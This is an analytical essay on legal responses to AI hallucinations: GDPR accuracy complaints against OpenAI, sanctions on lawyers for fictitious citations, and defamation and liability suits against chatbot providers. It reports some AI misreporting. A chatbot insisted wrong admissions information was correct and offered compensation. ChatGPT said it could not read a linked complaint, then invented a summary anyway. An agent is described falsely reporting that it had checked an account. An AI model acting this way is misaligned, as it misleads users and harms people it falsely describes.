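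The ICO also points out that some personal data need not be accurate, including opinions and out-of-date historical records. The accuracy required depends on the purpose. This is difficult to apply to chatbots, because the same product writes biographies and comic stories. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that a hallucinated statement counts as personal data only if it appears factual. A reader would take the sentence about Brackwell's fine as fact, but not a story in which she robs a bank on the moon.

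Jansen uses "hallucination" only for false information that a model newly generates, not for errors it repeats from its training data. The accuracy principle covers both kinds of error, whether the model guessed or repeated an uncorrected news story, but the cause affects which steps are reasonable.

### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints about false output from ChatGPT. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes one on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date and said correction was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block true information about them. noyb asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate, order OpenAI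 to comply and impose a fine.

ChatGPT could have avoided the inaccuracy by replying that it did not know the date, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays. No one would have had to find the correct date.

The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns a far more serious falsehood. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). The reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Such details make a false story more believable and its subject easy to identify. noyb wants the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model.

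OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint involved an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since added online search, which improves accuracy. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that noyb had released only a screenshot, not the whole conversation. Earlier messages might have influenced the answer. noyb replies that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that the answer also appeared in other accounts, but it has not published evidence of this. An answer shown once can still be inaccurate, but regulators would need the full conversation to determine its cause and choose a remedy.

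Neither complaint has produced a decision. Under the GDPR, cross-border complaints usually go to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, which for OpenAI is Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority first tried to settle the case, and that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The Irish regulator had taken the lead on the Norwegian complaint by June 2025. noyb still listed the Austrian case as pending in October 2026 and the Norwegian one as pending in November 2026.

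There is little sign that accuracy has been a priority in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of AI supervision. Its observations have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy.

### Why a disclaimer is not enough

ChatGPT carries the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." noyb argues that OpenAI can't avoid its duty of accuracy by adding this notice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, had already addressed the point through its ChatGPT taskforce.

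The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (May 2024) presents the taskforce's preliminary findings. The taskforce considered OpenAI's transparency measures useful for preventing misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). It still expected companies to tell users explicitly that generated text may be "biased or made up", according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

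The duty to warn helps the person reading about Anna Brackwell, while the accuracy principle protects Brackwell herself, who may never see the answer or the warning. Even a reader who heeds the warning may come away suspicious of her.

Jansen's test is whether a statement appears factual, and a disclaimer could still affect that. A product that labelled every reply as fiction would have a better argument than a chatbot that offers biographies with a disclaimer in small print. The taskforce also does not say what would be sufficient, and its findings are not a ruling on either of noyb's complaints. No provider can promise that its model will never produce a false sentence about anyone.

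### Correcting a record, blocking an answer and retraining a model

If an ordinary database had a field for Brackwell's regulatory penalties, an employee could delete the false fine, and every later search would return the corrected file. A language model's information about her, if it has any, is spread across parameters that also affect what it writes about everyone else, so there is no such field to correct.

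OpenAI described the problem in a separate case, which began when someone in the Netherlands asked for a copy of their data. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data did not link information to particular identities and had no index of people. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but did not find the complainant's. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant did not respond to the regulator's final letter, so the case closed without a ruling on whether this was adequate.

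For the false sentence about Brackwell, a provider has four main options:

| Remedy | What the provider changes | When it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a stored record | The page or database that the chatbot searches | The false fine came from that record | The model may guess if the search finds nothing |
| Block the output | A filter that withholds answers about Brackwell | The provider needs to stop the statement quickly | True information disappears too, and a question about "the founder of Brackwell Foods" may get past the filter |
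| Fine-tune the model | The parameters, through further training on selected examples | The model can learn to abstain about people it knows little about | A new wording may bring the falsehood back, or the model may abstain when it knows the answer |
| Retrain from scratch without certain data | The training data and all the parameters | The falsehood was in the training data | If the model guessed, there is no false document to remove |

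noyb argues that Holmen can't be sure the false data is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. That would be a reasonable demand if a document in the training data had accused him of murder. But if ChatGPT made up the story, retraining without any documents about him would produce a model that knew less about him and could still invent another one. OpenAI's offer to filter a person's data out of future training has the same weakness. It may serve someone who wants privacy, but someone who wants a correct biography might be better off if the model had more information.

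The legal dispute depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, blocking the false statement could be a complete remedy. The EDPB rejected a general answer in December 2024 and called for a case-by-case assessment of whether anyone could extract personal data from a model. If a model does contain the false statement, noyb has a stronger case that blocking only hides it.

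China's measures require a provider that finds illegal content both to stop generating it and to fix the problem, for example through further training.

### Answers that are true but misleading

A chatbot might write "The regulator investigated Brackwell Foods for fraud in 2023" and leave out that the regulator closed the case without a penalty. The sentence is true, but a reader will probably think worse of the company. Li and colleagues argue that rules centred on accuracy miss answers like this, along with flattery, oversimplification and false impressions of consensus. Their wider claim, which they call the "accuracy paradox", is that pursuing accuracy can make some of these harms worse.

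Part of the argument concerns trust. As a system becomes more accurate, people check it less, so the remaining errors are more likely to get through. If checking always reveals an error, the share of answers containing an unnoticed error is

error rate × (1 − share of answers checked)

If a system has a 10% error rate and users check half its answers, 5% of answers contain an unnoticed error. If the error rate falls to 6% but users check only a tenth of the answers, the figure rises to 5.4%, so a more accurate system can leave more errors unnoticed. Once the error rate drops below 5%, however, users are better off than before even if they check nothing, unless they also start relying on the system for more serious decisions.

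Li and colleagues also argue that developers under pressure to be accurate will favour safe, mainstream answers. They cite an experiment in which 293 writers produced stories with or without AI help, and the assisted stories were more alike. In another study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of cases when it could tailor its arguments to the person. These findings support their concern about uniformity and persuasion, but neither study tested whether an accuracy rule causes either problem. Accuracy scores that reward a model for declining to answer could even make it less likely to express false certainty.

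In their most troubling example, a user reported that ChatGPT had promoted a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer apologised, called it a hallucination and denied that the company ran advertisements. Li and colleagues note that outsiders would find it hard to rule out a commercial motive. Because the link worked, a check for factual errors might have found nothing wrong, and calling the incident a hallucination did not explain how it happened.

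Existing law addresses more of this problem than Li and colleagues' review of the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act suggests. Article 16 of the GDPR also lets people have incomplete data completed, so if the misleading sentence concerned Anna Brackwell, she could ask the controller to add how the investigation ended. EU consumer law, the basis of the AGCM cases, can treat a commercial practice as misleading even when the information is factually correct. Neither rule would do much about an oversimplified history lesson, so their argument that the law leaves a gap is stronger there.

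They respond by widening the word "hallucination" to cover such answers, whereas Kim and colleagues want to divide it. The wider definition draws attention to harms that a fact-checker would miss. But if a regulator ordered a company to reduce hallucinations in this sense, the company would not know whether to add missing facts, make the model less agreeable or present more points of view.

Li and colleagues' proposals depend much less on the broad word "hallucination". They want audits of the provider, the model and each use of it. The model audit would separately assess whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, how often it hallucinates, when it abstains and how it signals uncertainty. A regulator could adopt this plan and refer to flattery by name instead of calling it hallucination, much as NIST gives excessive reliance its own heading.

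### General duties and rules for particular fields

A duty that names no type of error is harder to evade. EU law has required personal data to be accurate since 1995, and the principle needed no amendment to cover chatbots. If the law prohibited "hallucinations", a company could argue that its false statement was not one because the model had hedged, or because the claim came from its training data. Researchers have proposed definitions that would support both arguments. Under the accuracy principle, Brackwell need only show that the statement about her is inaccurate for its purpose.

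General wording gives engineers little guidance. "An appropriate level of accuracy" could mean different things for a tool that sorts job applications and a tool that marks exams, and a provider may not learn what it means until a regulator objects. Technical standards can supply the detail, but they take years to write.

There is a strong case for naming specific types of error in rules for medical AI. A rule that required only a low hallucination rate might not cover omissions, such as an allergy left out of a hospital summary. With separate limits and tests for invented and omitted information, providers would know what to measure and hospitals would know what to check.

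FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, has a rule on communications with the public that prohibits false or misleading statements, whatever technology a firm uses. Its 2026 oversight report also warns firms about hallucinations, such as misinterpreted rules and wrong client or market data. These examples help firms design tests, but the general rule also covers errors that nobody thought to list. For instance, an older list of chatbot errors might have included invented quotations but not an agent's false report that it had checked an account.

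## Fabricated citations and the lawyers who file them

Even before lawyers began using chatbots, courts held them responsible for the contents of any court document they signed, whoever drafted it. Judges have therefore punished lawyers for invented citations without deciding what counts as a hallucination, and often without finding out which program produced the citations.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a personal injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to Avianca's request to dismiss the claim. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply and filed it on 1 March 2023. It cited six court decisions that did not exist. Two weeks later, Avianca told the court that it could not find several of them, and in April the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the lawyers to produce copies. They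 filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they "did not begin to dribble out the truth" until 25 May, after Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

In June, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

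### How a signature leads to a sanction

Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role". The main one is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing a document, a lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. An invented decision cannot meet that test. Castel wrote that a "fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line quoted by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Looking the case up is the most basic inquiry and would have exposed the problem. If the case does not exist, the court can therefore conclude both that the citation is false and that the signer did not check it, without knowing whether the error came from a model's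 guess or a failed search.

This liability is based on fault, and the fault is failing to check. A lawyer who relied on a printing error in an official law report would probably have made a reasonable inquiry. Castel also required bad faith, because he had raised the issue himself and the lawyers had not had the usual chance to withdraw the document first. He found bad faith in their "conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court.

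Under Rule 11, a judge can order a payment to the court or to the other side, or require the lawyer to take some other step, but the sanction must be no more than is needed to deter a repeat. Judges can also use the court's inherent powers over a case, which can harm the client. In the *Flycatcher* case, the lawyer argued that "only" 14 of 60 cited cases were hallucinations. The judge struck out the filings and entered judgment against the client, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

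The cause of a fabricated citation can matter little to a court. In *State v. Smith*, before the Nebraska Supreme Court, a lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but denied using generative AI to write that section. On 4 December 2026, the court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel, without determining where the citations came from, as Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports.

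### What *Ayinde* requires of lawyers and their managers

There is also no agreed explanation for the fake citations in the leading English case, *Ayinde v Haringey*. A barrister cited five fake authorities in a claim against a London council, and Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that nobody had established who or what created them. The barrister denied using AI. In June 2025, two High Court judges reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it. Either was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but the judges decided against starting any, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator.

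In a second case at the same hearing, a solicitor had filed legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for the accuracy of legal research. Under its ruling, lawyers must therefore check AI-assisted work done by others as well as their own.

Dame Victoria Sharp, who presided, warned that sanctions could range from a public admonishment to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Police referral is meant for the worst cases, such as deliberately giving a court false material to interfere with justice. The court also called on managing partners and the heads of barristers' chambers to take practical and effective measures, because published guidance had not been enough, and said it would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

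American rules put similar pressure on firms. Mata's lawyers shared their penalty with their firm, and the American Bar Association has told managing lawyers that they "must establish clear policies" on generative AI. But a policy does not guarantee that anyone checks a particular brief. In Delaware, the lawyer who signed a brief with fabricated quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

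### A prosecutor's imaginary precedent

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has cited nonexistent authorities in at least two cases. On 29 October 2026, the High Court ruled on a 14-year-old boy's challenge to the decision to keep prosecuting him for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11 (*R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*). A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The judges wrote, "It turned out, and it is agreed, that this decision does not exist" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

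The prosecutor replied that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers argued that that case did not contain her legal points either.

The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the boy's challenge. They had to decide whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, regardless of the case cited for them. The boy's barrister accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. A false citation can therefore accompany a correct statement of the law. The court did not indicate it would take any action over the citation.

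Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) points out that the judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* reported that it understood the nonexistent case had come from an AI summary in an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that it had a strict AI policy, with human checks for accuracy, and attributed the error to legal research on the internet.

In the other case, an extradition appeal decided in July, the CPS accepted that generative AI was the likely source of two nonexistent authorities, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026). A junior barrister had copied them from a CPS document into a new one. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the lawyers later dropped them from their main written argument without saying there that they were false. According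 to the training company VinciWorks, the CPS said the root cause was the lack of verification, not the technology.

### What judges call the error

Judges use several names for these errors. Castel wrote of "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes". In a dispute between tax lawyers, an English judge described the use of "generative AI hallucinations" as "unacceptable", according to a *Guardian* report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, referred to "cases of hallucination by lawyers" (quoted by the legal data company Vaquill, 2026), wording that attributes the hallucination to the lawyers.

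The word used can still affect how people see the lawyer. "Fabricated" may suggest that the lawyer forged a case, while "hallucinated" suggests that software invented it and the lawyer failed to notice. "Fictitious" and "nonexistent" describe the citation without implying a cause, so they suit *State v. Smith* better. Axis Intelligence, which tracks AI failures, listed that case as a generative AI incident even though the court had not found that generative AI was involved.

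Blaming the software has not worked well as a defence. Schwartz told Castel that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases, but that did not explain why he and LoDuca stood by them after Avianca's warning. Other lawyers have made things worse by hiding the cause. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly violated his duty of candour when he blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose that they came from an AI platform, according to Brinsa. The orders collected by Vaquill include several more examples:

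| Case | What the lawyers did about the error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Did not alert the court, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (federal court in Oregon, 2025–2026) | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them | $110,204, the largest US figure involving a lawyer in an October 2026 count |
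| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, February 2026) | Did not accept responsibility or answer the court frankly | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, June 2026) | Asked to correct the filing without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

The amounts are hard to compare because the number of false citations varied and some totals can include the other side's legal fees. But the judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both indicated that more candour could have earned a lighter sanction. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, similarly concluded from 100 recent cases that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, and that concealment, delay or shifting the blame often affects how severe the consequences become. "The AI hallucinated it" is therefore a poor excuse for failing to check citations, but giving that explanation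 promptly can help the lawyer.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known database of these cases, in April 2025. It held 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but the database also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total includes cases without sanctions. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted in October, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 listed a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000. Only 117 named the AI tool.

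Charlotin divides the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated law. One filing can contain several kinds. The entry for *Mata* lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The fake opinions cited other fake cases, which may be why the entry lists ten fabricated items rather than six.

The database's categories do not always describe an AI error. In one early entry, a Brazilian lawyer sent an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT. The court fined the lawyer for litigating in bad faith. The database lists the fable, which is meant to be fiction, as a fabricated submission.

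### Why a misdescribed case is harder to catch

Suppose Brackwell Foods sues over the false sentence about its fine, and its lawyer wants to argue that a company can recover damages without proving financial loss. The brief might contain any of four errors:

| Error | What the brief contains | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A case called *Orchard Mills v. Tenby Press*, which no court ever decided | Searching a case database for the name and citation |
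| False quotation | A real case, with a sentence in quotation marks that the judge never wrote | Searching the judgment for those words |
| Misrepresented authority | A real case in which the judge did require proof of loss | Reading the judgment |
| Outdated law | A real case that supports the argument, but which a higher court has overruled | Checking a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a case |

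A search of a case database will show that *Orchard Mills* is missing, but it will find the misrepresented case at the citation given in the brief. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a case can also pass a citator check and look relevant when someone skims it. For a brief that cites 30 cases, finding them all might take half an hour, at a minute each, while reading them at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. Lawyers who use AI to save time will be tempted to stop after the search.

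Incomplete corrections can also make an error harder to find. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the other side told the court in January 2026 that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that, according to Brinsa, removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Anyone checking the new version for false quotations would have missed them. When the lawyer complained that his opponents should have spoken to him first, the judge answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" once fabricated quotations are before a court.

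A rule that only requires cited cases to exist would not cover this kind of error. Florida's 2026 rule requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A careless reader could take "accurately cited" to mean only that the name and page number are right. A federal judge quoted in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* was clearer, telling lawyers to make sure citations "accurately and fairly represent the underlying case law".

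In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson treat inventing a case and misrepresenting one as equivalent, because both put made-up law before the court. They are right about the harm, but misrepresentation is harder to prove. Lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a judgment means, so a lawyer accused of misrepresenting a case may have a reasonable defence that is not available to one who cited a case that does not exist.

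The difference also makes trends hard to read. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models, and told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". But Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that he was wrong to expect better technology to have solved most of the problem by now.

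Both could be right if models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones. If courts caught 90% of 100 filings with invented cases and 30% of 100 filings with misdescribed ones, a database would record 120 faulty filings. If filings with invented cases then fell to 20 and nothing else changed, it would record 48. The recorded number would have fallen by 60%, but the actual number by only 40%. *Texas Lawyer* suggested in November 2026 that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations, but a count of court decisions can't show how many of those errors go unnoticed.

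### Whether the vendor escapes attention

Courts sanction the lawyer even when a company sold the tool as suitable for legal work. Charlotin has also tracked legal software vendors' claims about hallucinations, and thought most of the main vendors had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). By Vaquill's count, roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries that name a tool involve a product sold to lawyers.

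A lawyer may also misunderstand what such a product does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that one of State Farm's outside lawyers wrongly believed that her AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations, and that nonexistent authorities appeared across eight court filings. This resembles a false report of a check, but here the lawyer misunderstood the product as a whole. A buyer needs to know whether a tool searches a legal database, checks citations or only generates text.

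Courts reply that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check. A lawyer may give the work to a junior colleague, a client or a program, but remains responsible for the result. In *Farris*, a 2026 case involving Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit said the risk of error remains even when a trusted legal technology provider backs the tool. The rule is practical because the signer is the last person who can check a document before the court and the other side have to rely on it. If a vendor's mistake were a complete defence, a dispute about a citation could also become a dispute about software, without the vendor in court.

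This reply is weaker for people who represent themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted, or 59%. Lee puts them at 64% of the UK entries, a figure that includes lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they have no professional training and no licence to lose. Hicks notes that many use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. For them, clearer information from the provider and free access to case law may prevent more errors than the threat of sanctions.

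Holding the signer responsible to the court also leaves open who should ultimately bear the cost. A sanctioned lawyer could try to recover the loss from the vendor by arguing that the product did not work as promised. The vendor would probably rely on its contract terms and the lawyer's failure to check the output. The type of error would matter much more in that dispute than at a sanctions hearing, because the vendor's promise might not cover every type. LexisNexis, for example, says its promise covered only linked citations, so a promise like that might not extend to a misdescribed case. A lawyer who wrongly believed that the tool checked citations would also have to show that the belief came from the vendor.

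## Suits against AI providers over false statements

A person or company that a chatbot falsely accuses has to persuade a court that the provider is responsible for the words, because nobody signs a chatbot's answer the way a lawyer signs a filing that cites an invented case. Three judgments have examined provider liability in detail. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for a Chinese provider in December 2025, and a Munich court ruled against Google in May 2026. Hallucinations featured heavily in the first two cases, but the word "hallucination" does not appear in the published reasons for the third.

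### The false summary in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts two American radio shows about gun rights and was a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group. On 3 May 2023, SAF sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on SAF's board and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade, wanted a summary of the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), in which the company asked for a ruling without a trial, describes what happened next.

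Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation, pasted only the web address of the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. This was true, as Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had no connection to the web and little knowledge of events after 2021.

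He kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary. It described Walters as SAF's treasurer and chief financial officer, and as the defendant in a suit over fraud and embezzlement. The model had the text of the complaint in the first conversation, but in the second it had little more than a web address containing "saf" and "Complaint", and it invented a plausible lawsuit.

Riehl already had the complaint and a press release about it, and he confirmed within an hour and a half that the summary was false. He and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, but OpenAI says there is no evidence that ChatGPT ever repeated it.

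### Three grounds for OpenAI

The court rejected the claim on three grounds, each sufficient on its own. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises them.

The court's first reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. The court asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, and a notice below the text box stated that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had previously received answers he called "flat-out fictional", and he did not believe this one.

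The second ground was fault. An ordinary claimant in Georgia must prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was false. The court held that Walters was a public figure on gun rights and had not proved even negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable AI provider would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not challenge this.

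The warnings therefore helped OpenAI both by making it less reasonable for Riehl to read the summary as fact and by serving as evidence that OpenAI had taken care. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, presents the hallucination warnings as part of its case on both points.

The third ground was that Walters had no recoverable damages. He admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

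### How far the warnings reach

The law professor Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that suits like this have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim. But he also thinks the case was so weak that other courts can learn only a limited amount from it. The facts support this narrower reading, because the only reader was a friend of the claimant who sat on the board of the organisation that had brought the real lawsuit and had the complaint in front of him. A customer who asks about Brackwell Foods before signing a contract has no such connections or document to check the answer against, even if the same notice is on the screen.

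A commentary from the think tank AEI defends the decision because it gives providers a reason to be open about their products' limits. That is a benefit, but a warning is also much cheaper than a more accurate system. If a warning were always a complete defence, a provider that displayed one would have little legal reason to spend more on preventing false accusations.

Inforrm (2026), a media law blog, doubts that disclaimers will stay effective as people come to trust AI and use it in their work. It also considers how Walters would have fared in England, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm to reputation. That is difficult when only one person read the statement and did not believe it, so Walters would probably have lost there too, but possibly without a ruling that a reasonable reader would have dismissed ChatGPT's answer.

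### What "hallucination" meant in the case

In *Walters*, OpenAI's expert used "hallucination" to mean output that contradicts the source material, while Gibson Dunn used it for any factually inaccurate output. Under the expert's definition, the summary probably was not a hallucination, because the model never had the complaint and so had no source to contradict. Nobody had to resolve the difference, because the on-screen notice used the phrase "inaccurate information" instead.

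The breadth of the word "hallucination" may have mattered more on the question of fault. OpenAI's evidence concerned its efforts to reduce hallucinations in general, such as training on enormous amounts of data and using human feedback. The error about Walters was much more specific. ChatGPT correctly reported that it could not open a document, then summarised it anyway. A claimant who described the error that way could ask what OpenAI had done to prevent it and whether ChatGPT could have withheld the summary.

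Evidence for such an argument now exists. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues described earlier, one added instruction prevented most made-up answers after failed retrievals. The experiment used a different model and came three years after Riehl's conversation, so it does not show that OpenAI was careless in 2023. Walters never tried to show that an easy precaution was available, but a future claimant could use research like this to do so.

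### The chatbot that offered 100,000 yuan

In early 2025 a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, it repeatedly responded that the information was right. It then generated an offer of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved false, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) bases its account of the decision on the court's announcement, because the full judgment was not public in February 2026.

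The court first held that the offer did not bind the provider. Under Chinese law only people and organisations can make a legally binding declaration, so the chatbot could not make one for itself. It was also not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the provider had programmed it to make such offers. The court also held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the offer, because generated text is so unpredictable. The outcome might be different for a business whose website chatbot misstates the business's own terms.

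The court classified the chatbot as a service, for which China's Civil Code requires fault. If it were a product, the provider could be strictly liable for a defect. The court reasoned that a chatbot's output has no standardised, stable quality that anyone could inspect, and that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation.

The first of those reasons is open to challenge. A manufacturer whose goods varied unpredictably between customers would not normally face a lighter rule for that reason. The concern about burden is stronger for a general chatbot, which takes questions on every subject and whose mistakes mostly do little damage.

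To decide whether the provider was at fault, the court considered three duties. A provider must strictly review output for harmful or illegal content, but Chinese law does not require it to guarantee that all other output is accurate. It must tell users prominently that answers are AI-generated and may be wrong, and give clear warnings on professional questions that involve personal safety or property. It must also use industry-standard technical measures, with higher requirements in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. These duties can change as the technology develops.

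The provider had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat. It had also completed the required security filings and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. The court found no fault and, according to CTILS, emphasised that Liang had suffered no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

Both this decision and *Walters* measured the provider against its industry. Goldman sees a problem with that approach, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller companies may struggle to match it. The whole industry may also neglect the same precaution.

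### Why Google's AI Overview was its own statement

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear with the ordinary search results. On 20 January 2026 a search for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an Overview that began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The Overview also linked the publisher to other companies and accused it of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

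The publisher had no connection with those companies. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publisher. This is the same kind of error as confusing Brackwell Farms with Brackwell Foods.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. After Google replied that it could not process the email, they complained again through an online form. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so the system could evidently distinguish the two.

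The regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction on 28 May, for which the publisher did not have to prove fault. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why Google still had a serious defence. German courts treat ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, which are liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. Google argued that an Overview deserved the same treatment because it only displayed other people's information.

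The court held instead that Google was a direct interferer, because the Overview was its own statement. The Overview answered the query in its own words and arranged the material under headings found in none of the sources. "Above all", the court reasoned, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it had to answer for the results. (California's AB 316 similarly prevents a defendant from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy.)

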